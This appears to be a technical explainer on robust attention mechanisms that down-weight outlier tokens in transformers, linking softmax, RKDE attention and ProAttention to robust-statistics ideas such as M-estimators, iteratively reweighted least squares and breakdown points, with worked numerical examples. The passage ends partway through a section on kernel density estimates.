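# Robust attention mechanisms that down-weight outlier inputs in transformers

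## Attention as a weighted average, and how robust statistics protects an average

A transformer is a neural network that processes its input as a set of tokens, which are words or pieces of words in text and small patches in an image. Nearly all current language models and many image classifiers are transformers. Their characteristic component is the attention layer, which replaces each token's internal description with a weighted average of information from all the tokens. A single extreme value can pull an average far from the other values. Robust attention methods change the averaging step to give less weight to tokens that differ sharply from the others.

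Since the 1960s statisticians have worked on estimating the centre of a set of measurements when some of the measurements are wrong, and robust attention uses their estimators with few changes. *Designing Robust Transformers using Robust Kernel Density Estimation* (Han, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) presents RKDE attention, which gives less weight to tokens that lie where few others do. *ProTransformer* (Hou, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents a layer called ProAttention, which gives less weight to tokens that lie far from the average. Both methods use the same rule for turning a distance into a weight, which can be shown with five numbers.

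### From tokens to an average

The network represents each token as a vector $x_j$, which is a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies this vector by three matrices learned during training to produce three new vectors, called the query, the key and the value.

$$q_j = W_Q x_j, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

To update token $i$, the layer compares that token's query with the key of every token $j$. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The sum is large when the vectors point the same way. Dividing by $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the number of entries in a key, keeps the scores in a moderate range. The softmax function then turns the scores into shares by raising $e$ to the power of each score and dividing by the total. With $N$ tokens, the attention weight $a_{ij}$ and the output $z_i$ are

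$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i^\top k_j/\sqrt{D})}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\exp(q_i^\top k_m/\sqrt{D})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{ij}\,v_j.$$

For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A transformer runs several of these computations in parallel and stacks many layers of them, but each computation has this form.

Softmax makes every weight in the formula positive, so every token in the sum has some influence on the output. The weights depend on the query and keys but not on the values, so a token whose key matches the query gets its full weight even if its value is an extreme outlier. From here on, we consider one query at a time and drop the index $i$, so that $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$. If $v_j$ changes by some amount, the output changes by $a_j$ times that amount, and the formula puts no limit on this change.

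### Averaging is least squares

Hou and colleagues build their method on a fact about averages that holds for attention without any approximation. Suppose one looks for the point $z$ that minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to the values:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z \rVert^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sum_j 2a_j(z - v_j) = 0$, and because the weights add up to one, the solution is $z = \sum_j a_j v_j$. That is the attention output. The same result follows without calculus. Write $\bar v$ for the weighted average and expand the square:

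$$\sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - z \rVert^2 = \sum_j a_j \lVert v_j - \bar v \rVert^2 + \lVert z - \bar v \rVert^2.$$

Only the last term depends on $z$, and it is zero only at $z = \bar v$. Transformers aren't trained to solve this problem, but any weighted average whose weights sum to one is a least-squares fit, so the known weaknesses of least squares also apply to the attention output.

A weighted average is sensitive to outliers because it minimizes the squared distances to the values. For example, if five tokens have equal attention weights of 0.2 and values of 1, 1.2, 0.8, 1 and 10, their average is $14/5 = 2.8$. Four of the values are close together, but the average is not close to any of the five.

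The fit ends up at 2.8 because the distances are squared. At $z = 1$, in the middle of the other four values, the value 10 contributes $9^2 = 81$ to the (unweighted) sum and the other four together contribute 0.08. Moving from 1 to 2.8 reduces the contribution of the 10 by 29.16, to 51.84, and raises that of the other four by only 12.96, to 13.04. With absolute distances, the same move reduces the contribution of the 10 by 1.8 but raises that of the other four by 6.8, so the sum increases.

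This carries over to transformers only if a corrupted or attacked input pushes values away from the average, since a defence based on distance could not detect it otherwise. Hou and colleagues report that adversarial attacks, meaning deliberate changes to the input meant to cause errors, significantly increase the distances $\lVert v_j - z \rVert$.

### Replacing the square

One remedy is to replace the square with another function, as Peter Huber did in 1964. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, describes Huber's work as the founding paper of a stability theory for statistical procedures. In the usual definition, given by Loh (2025) in *Short course on robust statistics*, an M-estimator is the value $T$ that minimises $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$, where $\rho$ is a symmetric function called the loss. The M stands for "maximum likelihood type".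 *M-estimates and robust location estimates* (2003), lecture notes that follow Huber's textbook *Robust Statistics* (1981), proves that squared loss gives the mean and absolute loss gives the median, so both are M-estimators.

Applied to attention, the idea leaves the attention weights as they are and changes only the penalty on each distance:

$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \sum_j a_j\, \rho(r_j), \qquad r_j = \lVert v_j - z \rVert.$$

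The distance $r_j$ is the residual of token $j$. As $z$ moves, $r_j$ changes at the rate $(z - v_j)/r_j$, so setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$\sum_j a_j\, \frac{\rho'(r_j)}{r_j}\,(z - v_j) = 0.$$

Now call the fraction $w(r) = \rho'(r)/r$ and solve for $z$:

$$z = \frac{\sum_j a_j\, w(r_j)\, v_j}{\sum_j a_j\, w(r_j)}.$$

So the robust estimate is again a weighted average. Each attention weight picks up an extra factor that depends only on how far the token's value lies from the estimate, and division by the new total makes the shares add up to one again. Multiplying $\rho$ by a constant changes nothing, since the constant cancels. (Notation varies here. Most statistics texts write $\psi$ for the derivative $\rho'$, while Han and colleagues write $\psi$ for the whole weight $\rho'(r)/r$.)

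The product $w(r)\,r = \rho'(r)$ measures how hard a token at distance $r$ pulls on the estimate per unit of attention weight. For squared loss, the pull grows in proportion to the distance. Every robust loss limits the pull, and the table shows how. Hou and colleagues give the formulas for the squared, absolute, Huber and minimax concave (MCP) losses. The Hampel and Welsch losses, which Han and colleagues list as options for their method, appear in their textbook forms.

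| Loss | $\rho(r)$ | Weight $\rho'(r)/r$ | Redescending? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $r^2/2$ | $1$ | No: pull grows without limit |
| Absolute | $r$ | $1/r$ | No: pull stays at 1 |
| Huber, threshold $\delta$ | $r^2/2$ up to $\delta$; then $\delta r - \delta^2/2$ | $1$ up to $\delta$; then $\delta/r$ | No: pull stays at $\delta$ |
| Hampel, thresholds $a<b<c$ | $r^2/2$ up to $a$; $ar - a^2/2$ up to $b$; $\frac{a(b+c-a)}{2} - \frac{a(c-r)^2}{2(c-b)}$ up to $c$; then constant | $1$ up to $a$; $a/r$ up to $b$; $\frac{a(c-r)}{(c-b)\,r}$ up to $c$; then $0$ | Yes: no pull beyond $c$ |
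| Welsch, scale $c$ | $\frac{c^2}{2}\left(1 - e^{-r^2/c^2}\right)$ | $e^{-r^2/c^2}$ | Yes, in the limit: pull fades towards 0 |
| MCP, threshold $\gamma$ | $r - r^2/(2\gamma)$ up to $\gamma$; then $\gamma/2$ | $1/r - 1/\gamma$ up to $\gamma$; then $0$ | Yes: no pull beyond $\gamma$ |

Huber (1984), in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators*, calls a loss "redescending" if its derivative falls back to zero at large distances. The derivatives of Hampel's loss and MCP reach exactly zero, so a value far enough away has no effect on the estimate. Hampel's loss treats nearby points as least squares does, and its derivative then stays constant over a range of distances before falling. MCP's derivative starts to fall immediately, and close to the estimate MCP behaves like absolute loss, with very large weights.

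### Iteratively reweighted least squares

The formula for $z$ is circular because the weights depend on the residuals, which depend on $z$. The usual solution is to start with a guess for $z$, compute the residuals and weights, take the weighted average as the new $z$, and repeat. Each round solves a weighted least-squares problem, so the method is called iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS). It is also used routinely outside machine learning. For example, SAS's *M Estimation* documents a regression procedure that works this way and offers ten weight functions.

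Hou and colleagues show that repeating the process never increases the loss. Each round minimises a quadratic curve that touches the true loss at the current estimate and lies on or above it everywhere else. The minimum of that curve can't be higher than the current loss, and the true loss at that point can't be higher than the curve. The paper states the condition for this as $\rho(\sqrt{s})$ being "any non-convex function" of $s$, but the proof needs the tangent line to lie on or above the graph, which requires a concave function. The corrected condition holds when the weight $\rho'(r)/r$ never rises with distance, as is the case for every row of the table.

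The guarantee covers only the value of the loss, not whether the loss has a single lowest point. Absolute and Huber losses are convex, so IRLS cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is higher than the global one. Redescending losses do have such minima. With MCP and $\gamma = 4$, the five-value example has one at 10. A search that starts there gives the other four values zero weight, because they are beyond the threshold, and so it stays at 10, where the total loss is 8, even though the loss at 1 is only 2.39.

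In IRLS generally, the weight $\rho'(r)/r$ is undefined when the residual $r$ is zero. The numerical library NAG sets a separate weight for that case. For Huber's loss the natural choice is 1, but the weights for absolute loss and MCP grow without limit as $r$ approaches zero, so a program has to cap them.

Second, a threshold is meaningful only relative to the spread of the data. Statistical packages therefore divide residuals by an estimate of scale. When the scale is unknown, the SAS procedure alternates between updating the location estimate and updating the scale estimate. The ProAttention formulas contain no scale estimate, so $\gamma$ is in the units of the value vectors. If we multiply the five values by ten, keep $\gamma = 4$ and start from the mean, all five weights are zero.

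### The five values, step by step

Here IRLS starts at the ordinary average, 2.8. The attention weights are equal, so they cancel and only the robust weights matter. The table shows one round under absolute loss and one under MCP with $\gamma = 4$. The totals use unrounded values.

| Value | Distance from 2.8 | Absolute weight $1/r$ | MCP weight, $1/r - 1/4$ or 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.556 | 0.306 |
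| 1.2 | 1.6 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| 0.8 | 2.0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.556 | 0.306 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 0.139 | 0 |
| Sum of weights | | 2.375 | 1.236 |
| Sum of weight × value | | 3.650 | 1.261 |
| New estimate | | 1.54 | 1.02 |

Under absolute loss, the value 10's share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 6%, and the estimate moves to $3.650/2.375 = 1.54$. In the second round, the distances are 0.537, 0.337, 0.737, 0.537 and 8.463. The weights become 1.863, 2.969, 1.357, 1.863 and 0.118, which reduces the outlier's share to 1.4% and the estimate to $9.555/8.170 = 1.17$.

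After that, progress slows because the estimate of 1.17 happens to be only 0.03 away from the value 1.2. Absolute loss gives very large weight to the point nearest the estimate, even when nothing else justifies that weight. The value 1.2 therefore gets 69% of the weight in the third round, which keeps the estimate at 1.15. By the fifth round the estimate has fallen to 1.09, and it is still moving toward the median, 1.

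MCP reaches 1.02 in one round because the outlier's distance from the average, 7.2, exceeds the threshold, so the outlier gets zero weight. With $\gamma = 10$, the outlier would keep a little weight and the same round would end at 1.2. The result also depends on the starting point, the ordinary average, which the outlier has already shifted, and this example is a favorable case. If the fifth value were 30 instead of 10, the average would be 6.8 and all five values would be more than 4 away from it. Every weight would then be zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero.

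Under Huber's loss, an outlier's pull on the estimate is bounded but never falls back to zero. With $\delta = 1$, the four close values pull in proportion to their distance from the estimate, and the 10 pulls with strength 1. The pulls balance when $4(1 - z) + 1 = 0$, so $z = 1.25$. Replacing the 10 with a million leaves this estimate at 1.25 but raises the ordinary average to 200,000.8. Under MCP, the outlier loses its influence altogether, provided the search starts near the right group.

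### How much bad data an estimate survives

Statisticians compare estimators by how much of the data can be bad before the estimate becomes worthless, and by how much harm a very small amount of bad data can do.

The first is the breakdown point. Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace it to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971, with a simpler version for finite samples following in the early 1980s. Loh defines the finite version as the largest share of points that an adversary can replace with anything at all while the change in the estimate stays within some finite limit. For the mean that share is zero, since one point is enough to send it anywhere. For the median of $n$ points it is $\lfloor (n-1)/2 \rfloor / n$, which makes two out of five in the example. (Some authors count the smallest share that does cause breakdown, which for five points would be three out of five.)

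An estimator of a centre that moves with the data when all of it shifts cannot have a breakdown point above one half. If half the data sits in one cluster and half in an identical cluster far away, there is no way to tell from the data which half is genuine, and the estimate cannot stay close to both. Huber shows that any symmetric loss whose derivative is bounded and never decreasing has a breakdown point of one half, which covers the absolute and Huber losses. Losses that level off, such as Hampel's, Welsch's and MCP, typically have a breakdown point slightly below one half, so rejecting distant points completely gives no extra protection against breakdown.

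An estimator that avoids breakdown can still be inaccurate. In the earlier Huber example with $\delta = 1$, if two of the five values are a million and the other three are 1, 1.2 and 0.8, the pulls balance when $3(1 - z) + 2 = 0$, which gives an estimate of 1.67. The estimator has not broken down, but its estimate is 0.67 away from the centre of the good values, more than three times the distance from that centre to the furthest of them.

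Ke and Avella Medina (2026), in *The Threshold Breakdown Point*, call the classical breakdown point very pessimistic because it considers only contamination that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. They ask instead how many points must change to move the estimate by a given amount, and conversely how far $m$ changed points can move it. This seems more useful for attention, because even a modest shift in one layer's output can change a classifier's answer.

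The textbook results also assume that every point has equal weight, which is not true in attention. The corrupted tokens' share of the attention weight, rather than their share of the token count, has to stay below one half. If the value 10 has an attention weight of 0.6 and the other four values have 0.1 each, the weighted median is 10 and the Huber estimate is about 9.3, because the robust estimator now treats the four agreeing values as the outliers. One token can therefore break the estimate if the query attends to it strongly enough. An attacker who alters a token changes its key as well as its value, and so has some control over its share of the attention weight.

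The second measure is the influence function, the rate at which an estimate moves as the fraction of bad data, all at a single point $x$, grows from zero in an otherwise clean distribution. For the mean, Loh computes it as $x$ minus the mean, which is unbounded. For an M-estimator of location, it is proportional to $\rho'$ evaluated at the distance from $x$ to the estimate, the same quantity as the pull, so a loss with a bounded derivative gives an estimator with bounded influence. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) explains that bounded influence approximately limits the bias for distributions close to the clean one.

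The influence function approximates an estimator's behavior best when contamination is small. Loh reproduces a rule of thumb from Hampel et al.'s 1986 textbook *Robust Statistics* that extrapolating from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. For an estimator with a breakdown point of one half, those limits are about 12% and 25% contamination.

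Protecting an average against outliers makes it less precise on clean data. If measurements follow a normal distribution, the formulas in Loh give the median a variance $\pi/2$, or about 1.57, times that of the mean in large samples, because the median discards the information in the size of the residuals. A small amount of contamination can reverse the mean's advantage. The survey *Robust Estimation* reports that in one standard model of contaminated data, the mean's efficiency falls to about 70% at 10% contamination, where the median is more efficient.

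Huber's loss is a compromise between the two, and Huber derived the threshold that minimizes the worst-case variance for a given share of contamination. When more contamination is expected, the threshold should be lower, so that the loss starts to limit the influence of residuals at a smaller size. Solving the equation that Loh gives puts the threshold at about 1.95 standard deviations for 1% contamination and 1.14 for 10%.

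This theory assumes that the good points are noisy measurements of one underlying quantity, so distance from the centre is evidence of error. Under that assumption, discarding the 10 is clearly right. But the values in an attention layer describe different words or patches, which need not agree. If four of the five tokens are filler words and the fifth is the name the sentence is about, an output near 1 has lost the only token worth attending to.

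## Which tokens are outliers, and how far softmax attention already discounts them

The word "outlier" covers at least five properties of a token, and a token can have one without the others. Its key can lie far from the other tokens' keys, which RKDE attention penalises, or its value can lie far from the attention output, which ProAttention penalises. Its vectors can be unusually long. The token can be corrupted, meaning that a typing error or an attacker has put it in place of the right one. Finally, the word itself can be rare. A program can compute the first three properties from the vectors. Corruption depends on how the token got there and rarity on how often the word occurs in the training data, and the vectors record neither directly.

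From here on, an outlier token is one whose key or value is far from what would be expected from the other tokens, whatever the reason. Outlier tokens are only loosely correlated with corrupted ones, as the cases below illustrate. The entries on distance are expectations, because the actual vectors depend on the model, the layer and the rest of the input.

| Token | Corrupted? | Rare? | Far from the other tokens? | Should it count? |
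|---|---|---|---|---|
| The typo "excelent" in a film review | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the model can still read it |
| A proper name that answers the question | No | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| "not" in "the film was not good" | No | No | Key perhaps not, value perhaps | Yes |
| The one image patch that contains the bird | No | Within this image | Yes, if the rest is sky | Yes |
| A synonym that an attacker picked to flip the answer | Yes | Sometimes | Often not | No |

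A language model splits an unfamiliar spelling into shorter pieces, so "excelent" becomes fragments that probably fit the sentence badly. Discounting them does little harm if the review has other words of praise, but a lot if it has none. The word "not" is a harder case. It is one of the most common words in English, and its key may well resemble those of other function words. But it reverses the meaning of what follows, so its value presumably differs from its neighbours' values. A test on keys might keep "not" where a test on values drops it, and a sentiment classifier that drops it assigns the review the opposite sentiment.

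A token's distance from the other tokens does not show whether it is an error or useful information. For example, a photograph of a bird in an empty sky can have exactly the same pixels as a photograph of an empty sky onto which an attacker has pasted the bird. The two images then produce identical keys and values, so any rule that computes weights from those vectors must treat the bird patch the same way in both, and will be wrong in one of them.

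Classical robust statistics avoids the problem by assuming that the good data are noisy measurements of one quantity. Robust attention needs a substitute for this assumption, and the methods here all assume that corrupted tokens are mostly distant and that most distant tokens are either corrupted or dispensable. The synonym in the last row casts doubt on the first half of that assumption. TextFooler, a standard attack, swaps important words for synonyms until the classifier's output changes, and it accepts only replacements whose word vectors resemble the original's. Hou and colleagues set the minimum cosine similarity at 0.5, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. TextFooler therefore searches for corrupted tokens that are not distant, at least at the input.

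### What an attack does to the residuals

Hou and colleagues measured whether the vectors inside the network also stay close. They used BERT, a language model with twelve attention layers, on film reviews from the IMDB dataset. For each layer, they compared the squared distance between a token's value and the layer's correct output before and after an attacker altered the token.

The squared distance rises in all twelve layers, by between 13% in the second layer (6.36 to 7.20) and 60% in the eleventh (4.15 to 6.64). The distances themselves grow by only about 6% and 26% in those two layers.

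The assumption has some support, but the difference between altered and unaltered tokens is small for a method that relies on it. If we treat the averages as typical tokens and apply the MCP loss with a threshold of 4, as in the five-value example, the robust weight falls from 0.147 for an unaltered token to 0.123 for an altered one in the second layer, and from 0.241 to 0.138 in the eleventh. The altered token loses between a sixth and two fifths of its weight, and the loss rejects neither token outright. A lower threshold would reject more, but a single threshold low enough to reject the average altered token in the tenth layer, at 6.24, would also reject the average unaltered token in every layer from the second to the seventh, because those tokens lie farther from the output.

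The measurement also favours the defence in two ways. It compares each altered token with its own original, whereas a defence has to pick out the altered token from the other tokens in the same text. It also uses the correct output as the reference point, which a deployed model does not have. ProAttention starts from the output of the attacked text, which has already moved towards the altered value.

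### Attention sinks

Other tokens are extreme in how much attention they receive, which is far more than their content could justify. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of these tokens, called attention sinks. By one common criterion, a token is a sink if the total attention it receives from all queries exceeds the average token's by some large factor. In LLaMA and other widely used language models, the first token of the text frequently gets the most attention in 98% of the heads, the parallel attention computations within the layers. In BERT the sinks are the special markers that open a text or separate its parts, and in image models they are patches of plain background.

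A widely discussed explanation is that softmax weights must add up to one, so when a query matches no relevant key, its weight still has to go somewhere, and it goes to the sink. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing to the token it is updating. Su and colleagues discuss this as no-op theory.

A robust layer could interfere with the switch in two opposite directions. Suppose a sink has value 0 and takes 90% of the attention, while the other tokens all have value 5 and share the remaining 10%. The ordinary output is 0.5. If the sink's key lies apart from the other keys, a method based on key density might cut the sink's weight to a tenth of its original size. After renormalization, this raises the output to about 2.6 and turns a head that was nearly off substantially on.

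ProAttention identifies outliers by their values, so it treats the other tokens as outliers when the sink holds most of the attention weight. Here the output of 0.5 is close to the sink's value and 4.5 away from every other token's value. One round under absolute loss shrinks the output to 0.06, and one round of MCP with a threshold of 4 sets it to exactly 0, removing whatever small contribution the head was making.

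These are toy numbers, and how much either effect matters in a real model is an open question. Indirect evidence suggests that trained models depend on their sinks. Su and colleagues describe methods that save memory by discarding or skipping most earlier tokens but deliberately keep the sinks. Their survey also links sinks to unstable training and to errors from storing a model's numbers at low precision, and it covers attempts to remove sinks with gates or modified softmax. A model trained with such a change can learn another way to switch a head off, but a model that receives a robust layer only after training has no chance to do so.

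### Softmax as one round of reweighting

Ordinary attention already discounts some outliers, and a short calculation shows which. Suppose that every query and key has the same length $R$, as happens in models that normalise both. Expanding the squared distance between a query and a key gives $\lVert q - k_j\rVert^2 = 2R^2 - 2\,q^\top k_j$, and therefore

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt D}\right) = \exp\!\left(\frac{R^2}{\sqrt D}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt D}\right).$$

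The first factor on the right is the same for every token, so it cancels when softmax divides by the total. The second factor is the weight $e^{-r^2/c^2}$ of the Welsch loss, with $r = \lVert q-k_j\rVert$ and $c^2 = 2\sqrt D$. The attention weights equal those computed by one round of IRLS under Welsch loss if the starting guess is the query and all tokens begin with equal weight.

*The Transformer as a Polar State Estimator* (Racioppo, 2026) derives this result from a statistical model. In the model, each token is a noisy reading of a direction that all the tokens share and that rotates steadily along the sequence. Racioppo estimates this direction with the Welsch loss, which is bounded and so limits the influence of inconsistent readings. The estimate takes one step of iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) from the current state, which the query represents. Softmax follows from the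 choice of loss, and the rotation matches a standard way of encoding word positions.

Softmax attention already heavily discounts keys that point away from the query. With $D = 64$ and vectors of length 8, the scale $c$ is 4. A key at cosine 0.9 to the query then gets 0.45 times the weight of a key that points exactly along it, a key at cosine 0.5 gets 0.018 times that weight, and a perpendicular key gets 0.0003 times.

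But the starting guess decides what counts as an outlier. In the five-value example, IRLS started from the average of the data. Here it starts from the query, so it discounts tokens that disagree with the query, whether or not they agree with one another. Racioppo notes that if the round were repeated with fixed keys, the estimate would climb to the key-density peak nearest to the query, even if a much larger cluster lay elsewhere.

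Softmax attention judges tokens by their distance from the query, which partly protects a decisive name from being discounted. If the query matches names, the name's key is close to it and the filler words are the outliers. The query carries information about what the layer needs that the distances among tokens do not. RKDE attention and ProAttention let the other tokens influence each token's weight again, so they risk down-weighting the one token that the query correctly picked out. But relying on distance from the query also leaves an opening for attackers, since a corrupted token whose key matches the query is treated as an inlier.

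Racioppo reads a stack of layers as successive rounds of IRLS, an interpretation that is exact only while the observations stay fixed. In a real transformer, each layer has its own matrices, and attention layers are separated by feedforward layers, which Racioppo leaves out of the derivation. The keys therefore change from one round to the next, so the guarantee that IRLS never increases the loss does not apply to the stack.

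### Heavier tails

Welsch loss is one choice among several. Racioppo also gives a weight based on Student's t-distribution, which allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does. In the notation used here it is

$$w(r) = \left(1 + \frac{r^2}{\nu c^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)}.$$

As $\nu$ grows, the Student-t weight approaches the Welsch weight, so softmax is the limiting case. For small $\nu$, the Student-t weight falls faster than the Welsch weight at first and then more slowly. At $r = c$, the Welsch weight is 0.37 and the Student-t weight with $\nu = 1$ is 0.25. At $r^2 = 8c^2$, the perpendicular key of the earlier example, the Welsch weight is 0.0003 and the Student-t weight is 0.012, nearly forty times as large. The Student-t weight therefore discounts very distant tokens less than softmax does, although a token's influence still falls to zero under both as its distance grows.

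*Robust Filter Attention* (Racioppo, 2025), an earlier paper, contains the fuller derivation. It treats each token as a noisy observation of a hidden state that drifts over time under random disturbances. The layer uses a model of this drift to carry every earlier key forward to the query's position, rotating and shrinking it. It then divides the key's squared distance from the query by the variance that the model predicts for the gap between their positions, which gives $d_j^2$. If each comparison has its own unknown reliability, averaging over the possible reliabilities gives the loss $\sum_j \log(1 + d_j^2/\nu)$, up to a constant factor, and IRLS on that loss uses the weight $(\nu + D)/(\nu + d_j^2)$.

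As $\nu$ grows, however, this weight tends to 1 for every token, so in the limit it does not down-weight outliers. To recover the exponential weights of softmax, Racioppo uses $(1+d_j^2/\nu)^{-\kappa}$ with $\kappa = (\nu+D)/D$. This exponent is a modelling choice and does not follow from the account of noisy observations. The identity between softmax and the Welsch weight holds by algebra alone, but it makes the claim that statistics *explains* softmax look stronger than it is.

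Racioppo trained six-layer language models on 512-token passages from Wikipedia and tested them on longer ones. The table gives perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better. The first two rows show RoPE and ALiBi, two standard ways of handling word position. RoPE rotates queries and keys according to position, and ALiBi subtracts a penalty from attention scores that grows with distance.

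| Model | 512 tokens | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE | 27.93 | 40.55 | 100.63 | 202.36 |
| ALiBi | 28.59 | 27.30 | 26.54 | 26.30 |
| Robust Filter Attention, Student-t weights | 27.54 | 26.73 | 29.46 | 37.19 |
| The same with exponential weights | 27.98 | 27.16 | 28.95 | 33.51 |

Only the last two rows isolate the robust weight, so the large gap from RoPE can't be attributed to that weight alone. Student-t weights are better by about 0.4 up to 1,024 tokens and worse beyond that, by 3.7 at 4,096. Racioppo suggests that the exponential suppresses extreme deviations more aggressively, which fits these results. The model of growing uncertainty accounts for part of the stability on long texts. Without the variance that depends on the gap, perplexity at 4,096 tokens rises from 37.19 to 62.83, still far below RoPE's 202.36. The tests, including a second set on the BabyLM collection,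 used ordinary text, so they measure how the model handles length but not how it handles corrupted tokens.

### Long keys and untested values

The identity with Welsch loss requires keys of equal length. Without that condition, the same expansion leaves an extra factor:

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{q^\top k_j}{\sqrt D}\right) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert q-k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt D}\right)\exp\!\left(\frac{\lVert k_j\rVert^2}{2\sqrt D}\right).$$

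The second factor rewards length, and it can outweigh the first. Take a query of length 8 with $D = 64$. A key of length 8 at cosine 0.9 scores 7.2. A key of length 16 at cosine 0.5 scores 8, so it gets more than twice the weight despite being much less aligned with the query. If both keys had length 8, the second would score 4 and the first would get about 25 times its weight. Racioppo makes the same point more generally, noting that the raw dot product lacks the term that penalises long keys. A corrupted token with a long key can therefore attract attention from every query even loosely aligned with it.

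Normalising queries and keys closes this gap. QUEST, which Govindarajan and colleagues presented in 2026 as a robust form of attention, normalises only the keys and lets the query's length set how sharply each token attends. Equal key lengths are enough for the Welsch identity, because the squared length of the query is the same for every token in the sum and cancels. If one measures distance between unit vectors, $c^2$ is inversely proportional to the query's length, so doubling that length halves $c^2$ and discounts disagreeing keys more strongly. A corrupted token can still lengthen its own query, but this affects only its own update, and it can no longer gain weight with other tokens by having a long key.

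Normalisation also discards a vector's length, which Racioppo argues can signal how reliable a reading is. He cites evidence that the length of a word's vector reflects how informative the word is. The paper's proposed architecture, the Polar Transformer, therefore uses the length $m_j$ of each key to measure confidence, $\kappa_j = m_j^2/(\eta^2 + \rho^2 m_j^2)$, with learned $\eta$ and $\rho$. In the exponential version, each token's weight is $\exp(-2\kappa_j(1-\cos\theta_j)/D)$ before the weights are normalised, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between query and key. A long key then gets a high weight if it aligns with the query and a low one if it does not, and no length can raise its weight above that of a perfectly aligned key.

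The formula doesn't handle very short keys well, though. When $\eta$ is positive, a very short key has $\kappa_j$ close to zero, so its weight is close to 1, the maximum, in every direction. The token is then barely down-weighted for any query. The paper derives the architecture but reports no experiments with it, so it is unknown whether trained models produce such keys.

None of these changes applies to the values. In the statistical model, the vector that the layer tests and the vector it averages come from the same reading, so rejecting one rejects the other. A transformer computes keys and values with separate matrices, so a value can be an outlier even when its key passes the test. ProAttention adds a test of the values.

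Transformers add up values without normalising them. In Racioppo's derivation, this is the best estimate if all values share a common underlying length and the noise has a fixed size, because a longer vector then carries more signal. A long value is therefore strong evidence under that assumption, whereas ProAttention treats the same vector as a likely error if it lies far from the output. The derivation gives no reason to think that the assumption holds for corrupted inputs.

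### Outliers among in-context examples

Some direct evidence that softmax helps against outliers comes from a setting where the outliers are whole examples. Language models can learn a task from a few labelled examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. Li, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, studied what happens when some of the examples are bad. Their illustration is a prompt of short reviews in which any review that mentions James Bond is labelled "positive", whatever it says. The phrase is ordinary English, and the wrong label next to it makes the example harmful.

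In the paper's synthetic version, each example is a sum of patterns, one of which determines the correct label. Outlier examples contain an extra pattern, and their labels are random during training. The paper is mainly about Mamba, a non-transformer sequence model, and compares it with linear attention, which uses the raw query–key scores as weights without the exponential.

For a single layer of linear attention, Li and colleagues' guarantee of accurate predictions holds only when fewer than half the examples are outliers. This limit matches the best possible breakdown point, and for a similar reason. The layer adds up the labels of all relevant examples, so wrong labels can outweigh correct ones when they are the majority. The number of examples the guarantee requires grows steeply near the limit, in proportion to $\alpha/(0.5-\alpha)^2$ for an outlier share $\alpha$. Raising the share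 from 40% to 49% multiplies that term by more than 120.

They then tested three-layer transformers with one head per layer. With the outlier examples at random positions in the prompt, accuracy was as follows (guessing would give 50%).

| Share of outlier examples | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | 96.5% | 94.1% | 90.7% | 81.0% | 67.8% |
| Softmax attention | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 95.6% |

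Softmax attention also stayed accurate when the outlier examples were right next to the question. When outliers made up 50% of the examples, it scored 99.3% with them in this position, while Mamba, which favours nearby examples, fell from 99.7% to 82.7%.

The paper does not analyse why softmax does better, but the exponential is a likely reason. The outlier pattern adds a term to an example's score. In linear attention, that term shifts the example's weight by a fixed amount, however relevant the example is otherwise. Softmax turns the addition into a multiplication, so if training makes the term strongly negative, the weight of any example with the pattern shrinks almost to zero. That would also explain how softmax can tolerate more than half the examples being outliers without contradicting the breakdown limit, which applies to estimators that cannot tell good examples from bad. Here the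 outlier pattern marks the bad examples, and the models had seen bad examples in training. The paper's theory likewise covers only test outliers that contain a positive mixture of the training patterns. If an attacker used an unrelated pattern, softmax might discount those examples much less.

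## Reweighting keys by how well they fit the estimated density

Softmax attention compares each key with the query but not with the other keys. RKDE attention also compares the keys with each other and, for every query, gives less weight to keys that have few others nearby. Han and colleagues derive it by treating attention as a regression, so that the layer's output is a ratio of two estimated densities. They then replace both estimates with robust ones.

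### Attention as a ratio of two densities

Suppose each key–value pair is one noisy observation of an unknown function $f$, so that $v_j = f(k_j) + \text{noise}$, and the layer has to predict $f(q)$ for a new query. Let $p(v,k)$ be the probability density of the pairs (the joint density) and $p(k)$ the density of the keys alone (the marginal density). The prediction is the mean value to be expected at a given key:

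$$f(k) = \frac{\int v\, p(v,k)\,dv}{p(k)}.$$

Neither density is known, but a kernel density estimate approximates both by putting a small bump on every observed point and averaging the bumps. For a Gaussian bump the kernel is $K(u) = \exp(-\lVert u\rVert^2/2\sigma^2)$, where the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets the width. Leaving out the constants that give each bump a volume of one, the estimates are

$$\hat p(k) = \frac1N\sum_j K(k-k_j), \qquad \hat p(v,k) = \frac1N\sum_j K(v-v_j)\,K(k-k_j).$$

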